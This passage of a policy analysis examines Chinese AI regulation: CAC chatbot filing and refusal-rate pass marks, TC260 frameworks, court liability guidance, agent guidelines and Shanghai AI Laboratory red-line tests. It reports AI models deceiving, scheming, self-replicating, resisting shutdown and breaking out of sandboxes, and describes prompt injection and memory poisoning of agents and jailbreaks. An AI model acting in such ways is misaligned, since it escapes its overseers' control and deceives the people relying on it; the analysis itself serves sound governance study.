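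Some of the warnings also came too early for this explanation. Zhang Jun spoke about a stop button in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind. In 2024, TC260 issued technical requirements telling providers of generative AI to be careful with models that could "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". A warning in a technical document for companies would have done little to impress foreign diplomats. Xi has also raised the subject at home. He did so at the January study session, and he gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech.

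Beijing doesn't simply repeat foreign fears either. As Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, it has dismissed some calls to slow AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. This would be an odd way to win over worried Western scientists. It makes more sense if Beijing is mainly courting developing countries, which Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, considers its real audience. Diplomacy is a good explanation for CnAISDA's form and for Xi's decision to speak at an international conference, but a poorer one for technical warnings that few foreigners would read.

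### The state security minister's six risks

On a third view, when Chinese leaders promise "controllable" AI, they mean that the state will firmly control it, rather than the state's enemies or foreign suppliers. The argument is that security officials help decide which dangers matter, and they see AI chiefly as a contest between states. The measures they request would protect the Party's rule, its secrets and its access to technology.

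The best evidence is a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, that warns about two American models. Caixin reported that it appeared in the CAC's magazine. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

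Chen listed six risks, and the financial news site JRJ published his description of them in Chinese. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors cheaply. He put cyberattacks second and treated the two American models as signs of a new phase of "AI versus AI". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China. His other risks were espionage and data leaks, foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance, and a transformation of warfare.

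None of the six is about a system escaping human control. In five, the danger comes mainly from people or governments. The exception is social governance, where Chen mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned data, laws that lag behind technology, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. He does describe how owners could lose control of their AI agents, but to other people. He says that strangers could remotely take over the device permissions of open-source agents such as "Lobster", which became popular in early 2026.

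Chen's remedies follow the same pattern. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that gives early warnings, more research on chips and software, and faster lawmaking. The platform could help with runaway AI, but only if it is designed to detect it. Software built to find rumors and data leaks might miss a model that hides its abilities from evaluators.

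Chen's omissions support only limited conclusions. His ministry catches spies, so he naturally writes about enemies. TC260 covered models that resist shutdown in Framework 3.0, so the ministry and TC260 may have divided the work. Chen's list shows the security ministry's priorities, but it is weaker evidence of Xi's.

Legal commentary gives this view some support. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, the law scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026) discusses the AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law and says that lawmakers did not treat AI simply as a source of risk to be sealed off. His main examples of harm are face-swapping and voice cloning. Both are serious problems, but they involve people misusing software that they fully control.

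TC260's 2024 requirements are more precise about users' prompts than about dangerous model behavior. Providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row, or five times in one day. For models that deceive people or copy themselves, TC260 only asked providers to pay close attention and take care. An inspector could check the first duty from a company's logs but would struggle to check the second. Officials evidently had a much clearer idea of how to control speech than of how to control a deceptive model, although the science of detecting deception was also less mature.

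Academic work that finds no existential-risk framing in Chinese policy is weaker evidence than it seems. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that China ties AI policy to national development plans instead of adopting such a framing, and treats AI as a tool for stability and modernization. But they make this point in one paragraph that relies on a 2024 paper by Hine and Floridi, and their own close reading covers three American manifestos. Their paper also came out in August 2025, a month before Framework 2.0. Their account fairly describes documents such as the 2017 plan, but it can't establish what officials meant in 2026.

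### Where state security and AI safety overlap

The Party's desire for control gives it its own reasons to fear AI that could escape control. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, the American lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh starts from Chen's article and argues that both China and the United States have reasons to want stronger governance. Weng Chunlu, at the Party's own academy, writes of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in research funded by a national project on security law. Weng's work is about state security, but the catastrophe it describes need not involve a foreign enemy.

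The disagreement is over how hard it is to control AI. If good engineering and firm supervision are mostly enough, the important question is who controls the AI, and officials can concentrate on keeping it away from hostile actors. Researchers such as Bengio and Zeng doubt that anyone yet knows how to reliably control a very capable system. If they are right, an AI built by loyal engineers on Chinese chips could be as dangerous to the Party as a foreign one. CNA describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, which suggests that most of them lean towards the first view.

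State security and economic aims therefore explain most of the concrete measures officials have taken, while the scientists' concern better explains TC260's attention to deception and shutdown. The same government, and even the same person, can have both motives. Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive".

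### Actions that would tell the readings apart

Safety tests would be especially good evidence of what regulators mean by "loss of control". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Regulators' reasons for blocking a model would matter more than the number of tests. If they held back a leading Chinese model because it had resisted shutdown, even though its answers were politically acceptable and it ran on Chinese chips, they would be acting on the researchers' concern and accepting slower growth. Blocking models only for forbidden content or leaked data would suggest that regulators were concerned with state security.

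Limits on open-source models are harder to interpret. In July 2026, Arcesati noted press reports that Beijing might restrict access to some of them, but she couldn't tell whether the motive was concern about alignment or about losing valuable know-how to foreigners. The scope of any restriction would help to show which. Barring only foreigners from using a model would protect know-how, but officials who feared misalignment would also restrict its use in China, where a misaligned model would be just as dangerous.

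Arcesati also suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation of the industry. Funding for work on detecting deception or building reliable off switches would be good evidence of concern about AI systems themselves. The future of CnAISDA is a useful test of the diplomatic explanation. If it gained a budget, permanent staff and the authority to examine Chinese models before release, it would be doing much more than representing China abroad. Lu's suspicion would look more plausible if CnAISDA remained active mainly at summits.

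Outsiders may not see the most revealing decisions. A government that wanted only diplomatic credit would want foreigners to know about its safety measures, while one that was worried about a model might delay it quietly to protect the developer's reputation. Unless regulators published their reasons, foreigners couldn't tell whether a launch had been postponed over a hidden ability, a security flaw or banned content.

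## Binding controls on public AI services

Chinese regulators already delay, block and withdraw AI products, nearly always because of the content the products might give the public. The rules behind this, which are the heavy-handed part of the system, apply to companies that offer AI services to people in China.

### From news feeds to chatbots

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover services that use algorithms to choose what people see, such as news feeds, short-video apps, search engines and online shops. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), lists the main duties. Providers must explain the basic logic of their recommendations, let users turn personalization off, and limit what minors see and for how long. They may not use shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

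Another clause in these provisions, which has since mattered more for AI, requires a provider to assess the safety of its algorithm and file it with the regulator if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The CAC and the police ministry had used this phrase since 2018 for forums, chat groups, livestreams and other places where people voice opinions or organize. The criterion reflects a worry about rumors and crowds, and it is still the main trigger for state review of AI.

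The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. They cover software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual characters. The filing duty extends to companies that supply the technology for other companies' products, so a voice-cloning firm must file even if it only supplies its software to another company's app.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days after Chinese agencies signed those provisions. In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies responded with the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Under Article 4, services must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect people's rights and be adequately transparent and reliable. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing for services that meet the same trigger as in 2022. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use generative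 AI without offering it to the public in China.

### A chatbot from application to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Users could ask it about Taiwan or a local protest, and it could give a million people the same answer, so officials would almost certainly find that it has public opinion attributes. If the company had built the chatbot on a model that another developer had already filed, it would normally need only a lighter registration (登记) with the provincial office of the CAC. If only its own staff used the model, the company would need neither filing nor registration.

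The company prepares its evidence under GB/T 45654-2025, TC260's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is only recommended, but it spells out what the Interim Measures require, so an applicant has little practical choice but to follow it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the company must keep documents showing that its training data and data labeling follow the rules and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the chatbot, and the model must pass an assessment for 31 risks. These risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service.

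The standard contains numerical thresholds. TC260's February 2024 requirements, its forerunner, show how such an assessment works. They also listed 31 risks, and they set these pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
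| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The test's bank includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A chatbot has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

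Eight of the 31 risks in the 2024 text are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the country's image. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government and company policies, treats pressure on developers to avoid such categories as censorship. The eight also include terrorism, violence and pornography, which developers in most countries try to filter out.

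The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them. It sends the provincial office of the CAC the results, its question banks, its list of blocked keywords and an account of its training data. Provincial officials check the file and try out the chatbot, and the CAC's headquarters makes the final decision. The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review, which commonly takes several months. The separate algorithm filing is quicker and less of an obstacle, because a company can submit it up to ten working days after launch and officials then have 30 working days to process it.

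Article 17 doesn't mention a pass mark or official approval before launch. The CAC built the permit system largely through practice, and companies comply because the regulator can have an app withdrawn. When a chatbot fails, officials usually ask for changes, and the company cleans its data or adjusts its filters and reapplies. Failure mainly delays the launch, which can hurt a start-up badly if its competitors are already on the market.

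Once the CAC approves the chatbot, it publishes the filing, and the company must show users the model's name and filing number. The labelling measures of March 2025, in force since September 2025, add duties for everything the chatbot produces. A picture, for example, must carry a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata that identifies the provider. When someone posts the picture on a social platform, the platform must check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If it finds none, it must mark the picture as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it to be, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform detects signs of AI.

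Under the 2025 measures, a user can ask for content without the visible label. The company may agree if it makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months. This partly legalized the sale of watermark-free video to subscribers and made it easier to trace.

The CAC had listed 302 filed generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The list has grown since then, and in July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven services that run on phones, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). China had more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, according to the Guangdong news site Newsgd. Even if the number of filed services had tripled since early 2025, most of these companies would not have filed a model of their own.

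### Penalties and the amended Cybersecurity Law

If the Hangzhou company launched without permission, officials could warn it, order it to correct the breach and, in a serious case, suspend the service. Larger penalties have to come from the laws that the Interim Measures cite, especially the Cybersecurity Law.

The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new AI clause, Article 20, assigns tasks only to the state. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, notes that the article is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity. It describes the amendment as typical of a strategy of adding AI clauses to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

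Other parts of the amendment have more practical force. They raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst breaches, including failing to stop banned content when the consequences are especially serious. A suspension would still cost a leading developer far more than the fine, since users can switch to a rival chatbot within minutes.

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns. Merits & Tree reported that by July 2026, the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information. In February, the regulator cracked down on false information posted without AI labels, according to the firm's February issue. The product count may combine tiny add-on programs with major apps, so it is weak evidence of how strictly the CAC treats big developers.

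AI providers can also face criminal charges. The firm's January issue reports an appeal hearing in an obscene-content case, which it calls the first in China to end in a criminal sentence for AI service providers. The campaigns and the prosecution all dealt with harmful content or misuse. None is known to have involved officials stopping a model because it could help someone make a weapon or had resisted its operators.

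### The Supreme People's Court on who pays

After a service has been filed and launched, liability law determines who pays for any harm it causes. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). The 24-article opinion applies existing laws, such as the Civil Code, to AI. It guides judges throughout the country, but it is not a formal judicial interpretation, so they cannot cite it as the legal basis for a ruling.

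Under Article 3, someone harmed by an AI system must usually show that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law imposes strict liability, under which the defendant pays regardless of fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, how far its harm could spread, and what precautions the company took and could have taken.

For chatbots, the duty in Article 7 starts with a complaint. Suppose the Hangzhou chatbot falsely tells users that a doctor has been convicted of fraud. The doctor sends the company proof of identity and initial evidence that the claim is wrong. If the company doesn't promptly take steps to stop the chatbot repeating the claim, it is liable for the damage. A user who deliberately tricked the chatbot into inventing the story is liable too.

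Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, gave the reason in CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). A provider can't foresee what every user will type, and chatbots produce too much text for anyone to check each answer for infringement in advance. The rule is sensible for defamation, because a company can block a false claim once it knows about it. The court accepts that some harmful answers will get through, whereas the CAC requires tests and filters before a chatbot opens to the public.

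Two earlier cases show what fault means in practice. The lawyer Ivy Liang recounts one in which a user asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it wasn't, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case and explains that the strict rules on defective products didn't apply because the court didn't regard generative AI as a "product". In the other case, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held a provider liable for false AI output that had damaged a person's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest signals that Chinese courts will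 hold providers accountable, though the Nanjing court didn't impose strict liability either.

Machines that can physically hurt people face tougher rules. *规则转译*, by the law scholar Sun Haoliang (2026), explains that self-driving cars and other AI systems with a physical body come under product liability. It says that judges deciding whether a system was defective should consider its ability to learn and how much control the user had. Dividing AI systems by whether they have a physical body doesn't work well for software that gives dangerous advice, because a chatbot that helps someone culture a pathogen produces only text, but the eventual harm is physical.

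The people behind the opinion had different priorities. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the view at the meeting where the court's judicial committee reviewed the draft was that judges should curb developers' drive for profit and push them to take more responsibility for safety. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University recalled that the most debated concern during drafting was that new rules might hold back technology. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), he argued that a failure to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. The court left some contested questions open, including whether anyone owns the copyright in AI-generated work.

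According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges may find that someone who provides free open-source code modules, and has publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks, bears no liability. Shen's justification is that these developers charge nothing and can't control what others do with their work. The clause is among the intellectual property articles and refers to code, so it is unclear whether it would protect a company that published a model's weights and later faced a claim for deaths. Judges have some discretion under Article 2, which requires them to consider how open and closed models differ in how their risks spread and how well anyone can control them.

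Liability could still encourage precautions against catastrophe. Under Article 3, a developer that had skipped a well-known test for weapons knowledge would find it harder to argue that it had done what it could. But a lawsuit can compensate survivors only if they can trace their losses to a particular model and the company has enough money to pay them. After an epidemic, probably neither would be true, and it would make no sense to wait for a complaint before acting.

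### Could a launch permit catch a dangerous model?

Zhang and colleagues propose using the filing system to prevent catastrophes. Before registering a frontier model, a developer would have to test it for dangerous abilities and write a frontier safety policy, which identifies dangerous levels of ability and commits the developer in advance to particular safeguards if a model reaches them. Companies would add the policy to the documents they already keep and the tests to the assessment for the 31 risks.

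The proposal is practical because the permit already exists. The Hangzhou company expects to wait for official approval before it earns anything from its chatbot, so another test would lengthen a familiar process. A government that had never required permission to launch would first have to create the power to do so, probably against strong opposition from developers. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the standard's numerical thresholds show Chinese regulators are willing to set measurable requirements for AI models.

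A registry would be useful after launch too. If researchers discovered that a common training method led models to hide their abilities, the CAC could ask every developer on its list whether they had used it. Providers already watch for banned prompts and suspend users who keep entering them. With different filters, their monitoring systems could also detect someone who spent weeks asking how to make a virus more contagious.

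Regulators can also act quickly on dangers other than political speech. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent nicknamed "Lobster". China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. This was a limited success, because officials could order state-controlled organizations to restrict the software but couldn't recall it from everyone else.

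The content tests themselves would work poorly for weapons risks. They mostly check whether a model's answers are acceptable, and they tolerate a few failures, which is reasonable for rude or politically awkward answers but dangerous for weapons. If a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with a nerve agent, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Attempts aren't really independent, since users learn from each refusal, but that would usually improve their odds.

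A refusal test also measures whether a model declines to answer rather than what it is able to do. A model might decline every question and still have knowledge that a skilled user could draw out with a cleverly worded prompt. To measure ability, testers give a model long, multi-step tasks or compare how well novices do with and without its help. Both take far longer than running 300 questions, and the results are harder for a provincial official to judge. A company that tests its own model also has a reason not to search thoroughly for problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing can lead to underreporting, while government tests may become rigid.

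TC260 writes the standard, so it could improve the tests without a new law. Its February 2024 requirements already mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, and Zhang and colleagues see this as a foundation for a new standard. Developers could fairly object if the new tests had no clear pass mark, because officials could then delay a launch indefinitely. Under the proposal, developers could set their own thresholds, or regulators could set them and specify the safeguards that each one requires.

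A bigger problem is that the trigger for filing is influence over public opinion, which has little to do with the power to cause mass death. A protein-design model used by a few laboratories probably doesn't need the permit that a public chatbot does, although it could be far more useful to someone making a toxin. AI Safety in China describes a study in which researchers from Peking University, Princeton and elsewhere tried to make widely used protein models produce the sequences or structures of known toxins and viruses. They succeeded in up to 70% of attempts despite safety filters.

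The CAC and its partner agencies could add a second trigger based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. Such a rule needs a basis in higher law, and the agencies could cite Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which directs the state to strengthen risk evaluation and oversight. It is debatable whether that clause can support a testing duty for every developer of powerful models, and a general AI law would provide a firmer basis.

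Even a better trigger would come too late for some dangers if it applied only at launch. A developer may use a new model internally for months, without a permit, to write code or train its successor. A loss of control could begin during that period, and some of the breakouts that TC260 listed in Framework 3.0 took place in testing. Zhang and colleagues' proposal would partly address this, since a company would have to write its safety policy to account for future, stronger models. But officials would see the test results only when the company wanted to launch.

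Removing the research exemption altogether would put thousands of harmless university projects under review and slow the innovation that the government prioritizes. A narrower duty could require only the few companies training the largest models to report dangerous results as soon as they find them. This would be easier to enforce than a duty covering small models, because large training runs need a lot of hardware in a known place, while a student can train a small model on rented chips.

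Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into this system. The filing rules apply to a Chinese company's public chatbot but generally not to the release of its model's weights. In a *Science* article, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts present the exemptions for research and open-sourcing as a reason Chinese regulation is friendly to innovation. Some of them work at DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish open-weight models. AI Safety in China reports that the article nevertheless acknowledges "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggests a more cautious approach to frontier ones.

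One cautious approach would be to require tests for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a frontier model's weights. These tests could be more beneficial than tests of a chatbot, which the CAC can still suspend after launch. They would also have to be more demanding, because testers would need to retrain the model to remove its refusals, as users can, and then see what it could do.

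## Voluntary standards, testing and company commitments

China's chatbot standard sets a pass mark for politically sensitive answers, but no binding Chinese rule sets a limit on how much help a chatbot can give with a weapon. To address dangers from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), officials rely mainly on advisory frameworks, recommended standards and companies' own promises.

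### Why China still has no general AI law

Officials justify this light touch with the doctrine of agile governance. In Framework 3.0, TC260 describes this as watching the technology closely, matching measures to the level of risk and adjusting them continually, so that regulators are "running alongside" (随行伴跑) developers. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that three Frameworks in three years showed the same small, quick steps. Binding rules follow a similar pattern, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Each rule covers one technology or use and takes its legal basis from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

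A general AI law fits this doctrine poorly, and the government put it off. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for AI's healthy development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* concluded from that year's plans that Beijing was in no rush. The delay had advantages. A law written in 2023 would have focused on chatbots and would already have needed revision to cover agents. Strict duties might also have slowed Chinese developers while they were catching up with American ones.

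The delay matters more for frontier models. A regulator can write a small rule for companion chatbots because it knows what the product does and whom it might hurt. But a frontier model can write code, advise patients and plan laboratory work, so no single ministry is clearly responsible for it, and a ministry would need a basis in higher law to order tests.

Officials showed more interest in an AI law in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that this research was speeding up, according to The Straits Times. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up the legislation itself. Caixin reports that on 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, described the planned law as basic and comprehensive. Wang also promised separate legislation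 on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin gives no date for a draft.

Legal scholars have also written model laws. A group at Nanjing University became the third to do so, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, and scholars at Zhejiang University followed in October 2026. These texts have no official status, but those drafting official legislation could borrow their wording.

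### What the Framework asks of developers

TC260 pairs the risks in its Frameworks with countermeasures for the companies that build and run AI. During development, companies should keep weapons material out of the training data and be able to return to an earlier version of a model if an update goes wrong. Before launch, they should check outside tools for security holes. Once a service is running, they should keep logs, watermark its output and advise users not to enter sensitive data or rely on it too much. Geopolitechs gives most of these as examples of what TC260 added in Framework 2.0. A notice from SESEC, a European standards office in China, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, explains that TC260 rewrote its guidelines that year to cover a system's whole life.

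These are sensible engineering habits, and some would help in a crisis. Investigators could use logs to see what an agent did before it broke into another company's network. But a developer could adopt all these habits without finding out whether its model can design a virus.

TC260 made a bolder proposal in the first edition, in 2024. It wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, as well as systems used in particular sectors, and to require protective measures throughout their lives. It also wanted better tracing of how people use AI systems, to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction. Registration by computing power would cover a powerful model even if it had no influence on public opinion. Two years later, no ministry has turned this registration proposal into a binding rule. *The U.S. And China Agree On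 Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva security center GCSP, puts the threshold near 10²⁶ training calculations, but the 2024 text gives no number.

Since 2025, TC260 has graded risk by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and a bit bureaucratic, but TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. Three hypothetical systems show why it matters how those regulators combine the factors.

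| System | Setting | Capability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that recommends films | Harmless | Modest | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Diagnostic assistant | Hospitals | Moderate | Thousands of doctors |
| Unreleased frontier model | The developer's own offices | Very high | A few hundred employees |

If regulators averaged the factors, the unreleased model might get a lower grade than the hospital assistant, even though the unreleased model is the system most likely to escape control or help its developer build a more dangerous successor. If they graded each system by its highest factor, the unreleased model would get the top grade, but so would the film chatbot. A workable scheme for catastrophic risk would probably have to give the top grade to any system with very high capability, regardless of the other factors.

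TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes for new uses of AI. For example, a hospital might try a diagnostic agent on a few hundred patients while officials watch, and correct any mistakes the agent makes without being punished. This kind of sandbox is suitable when people can undo the mistakes. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities would also need what engineers call a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems. Framework 3.0 cites models that broke out of this second kind.

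Wen told CCTV News that a company that follows the Framework voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers. This gives companies some commercial reason to follow the advice, but the incentive is stronger for privacy or reliability, which customers care about when they choose a product, than for a model's knowledge of pathogens. Outside checks could partly make up for the weaker incentive. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and are written with the expectation that outside researchers will test open models. However, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission an assessment.

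### Guidance and benchmarks for AI agents

Framework 3.0 includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and its risk catalogue lists weak points in their permissions, planning, tools and memory. If a company lets an agent buy its supplies, for example, a thief could steal the agent's login, or the agent could misunderstand an instruction to cut costs and cancel essential orders. A hijacked plug-in could feed it false prices, and an attacker could plant a false bank account in its long-term memory, where the error might go unnoticed until the next payment. IAPP's *China's new AI rules*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, describes research on open-source agents that found similar problems: stolen credentials, leaked company data and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions trick an agent into unauthorized actions.

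On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers them highly significant because Chinese regulators had until then treated agents as one more application of language models. Under the guidelines, developers should improve how they discover, block and recover from improper behavior, and users keep the final decision. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the guidelines also divide agents into tiers, with mandatory standards, filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation for low-risk sectors.

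The document is labelled "implementation opinions" in its Chinese title, although City News Service calls it a set of regulations. A ministry would therefore still have to write a rule before it could punish a hospital software firm for failing to file its agent. But officials have now named sectors where they want voluntary guidance to become compulsory.

The tiers don't fit catastrophic risk well because they depend on where people use an agent. A coding agent at a software company could count as low-risk even if the same model were able to break into a hospital's network. Recalls are also limited, because a company can withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers but can't take back an open-source agent that customers have copied.

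Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, followed with a voluntary guide in June 2026. It grades assistant-type agents from L1, which meets basic compliance requirements, to L5, which can withstand skilled attackers over a long period. Xinhua reports that the guide covers every stage of an agent's work, from the user's request to cooperation with other agents. Under the guide, a person must review dangerous operations and any action that moves money, and agents used in government need an ideological safety check. Assessors inspect documents and settings and try to break into the agent.

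These levels are more practical than a list of principles, since a bank could require L4 in a contract. However, they mostly measure resistance to outsiders, so a high grade would be weaker evidence that an agent won't break rules on its own initiative. Xinhua also has a commercial interest. Its report on the guide recommends building agents on an authoritative knowledge base and gives Xinhua's news archive as an example.

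In spring 2026, a major Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on agent safety that mapped 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI sees the report as a move from occasional warnings about products such as OpenClaw to more systematic governance.

MIIT is also building a general safety benchmark. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research center led by the ministry invited companies and experts in July to help design it. The benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will feed models many unusual inputs, and human reviewers will help check for false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

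The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard companies use to file a public chatbot. MIIT's center says it wants to support compliance, so it probably built on the standard's list of risks. If so, the benchmark will help companies get their chatbots approved but do little to measure dangerous abilities. The jailbreak tests could be an exception if testers used them to look for weapons knowledge as well as forbidden opinions.

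### Red lines from a Shanghai laboratory

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, is China's most detailed public method for handling catastrophic AI risk. It was written by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the safety organization Concordia AI, not by a regulator. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a whole. Misuse includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and large-scale manipulation.

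A developer that follows the method first describes how a disaster might happen. It considers where people will use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. A model that can redesign a virus poses a different risk in a guarded laboratory than in a free app.

The developer then tests the model and compares the results with two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that the developer should not accept. A model below the yellow line, in the green zone, can go into ordinary use with monitoring. If the model falls between the two lines, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and restrict the model's use. If it is above the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. Under TC260's principles, officials should hold the safety bottom line, and these thresholds are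 a way to decide beforehand when a project has crossed it.

The thresholds are based on the "AI-45° Law", the idea that AI capability and safety should advance at the same pace, following a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. Despite its name, this is a goal rather than a scientific law. Capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on the scales chosen.

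In 2025 the laboratory published tests of recent frontier models in seven areas.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
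| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Testers couldn't rule out that most models were yellow |

The published summary gave no zone for the seventh area, collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line in any area. The biological result offers only limited reassurance, because the testers said they needed more detailed work on possible threats before drawing stronger conclusions. The finding on cyberattacks is now badly out of date, because Framework 3.0 refers to several later tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attack simulations by themselves.

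Concordia AI has tracked the trend since then with a Risk Index, a score that rises when a model becomes more capable and falls when its safeguards improve. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that over one year the highest score rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early, with some declines afterward. By August 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that its indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

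The index score depends on which tests Concordia AI chose and how it weighted them, so a 50% rise doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become 50% more likely, and the direction of the change is more informative than its size. In May 2026, Concordia AI also found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents by showing it many examples, but have no equally simple way to train out deception that testers may not notice.

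The Shanghai framework "requires" tests for extreme risks before release, as GCSP's article says, but only from developers that adopt it. The laboratory has no power over other companies, and no regulator has made the red lines compulsory.

### What companies have promised and disclosed

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up risk management teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research the safety of frontier systems. The commitments did not include setting thresholds for dangerous abilities or saying when they would stop a project.

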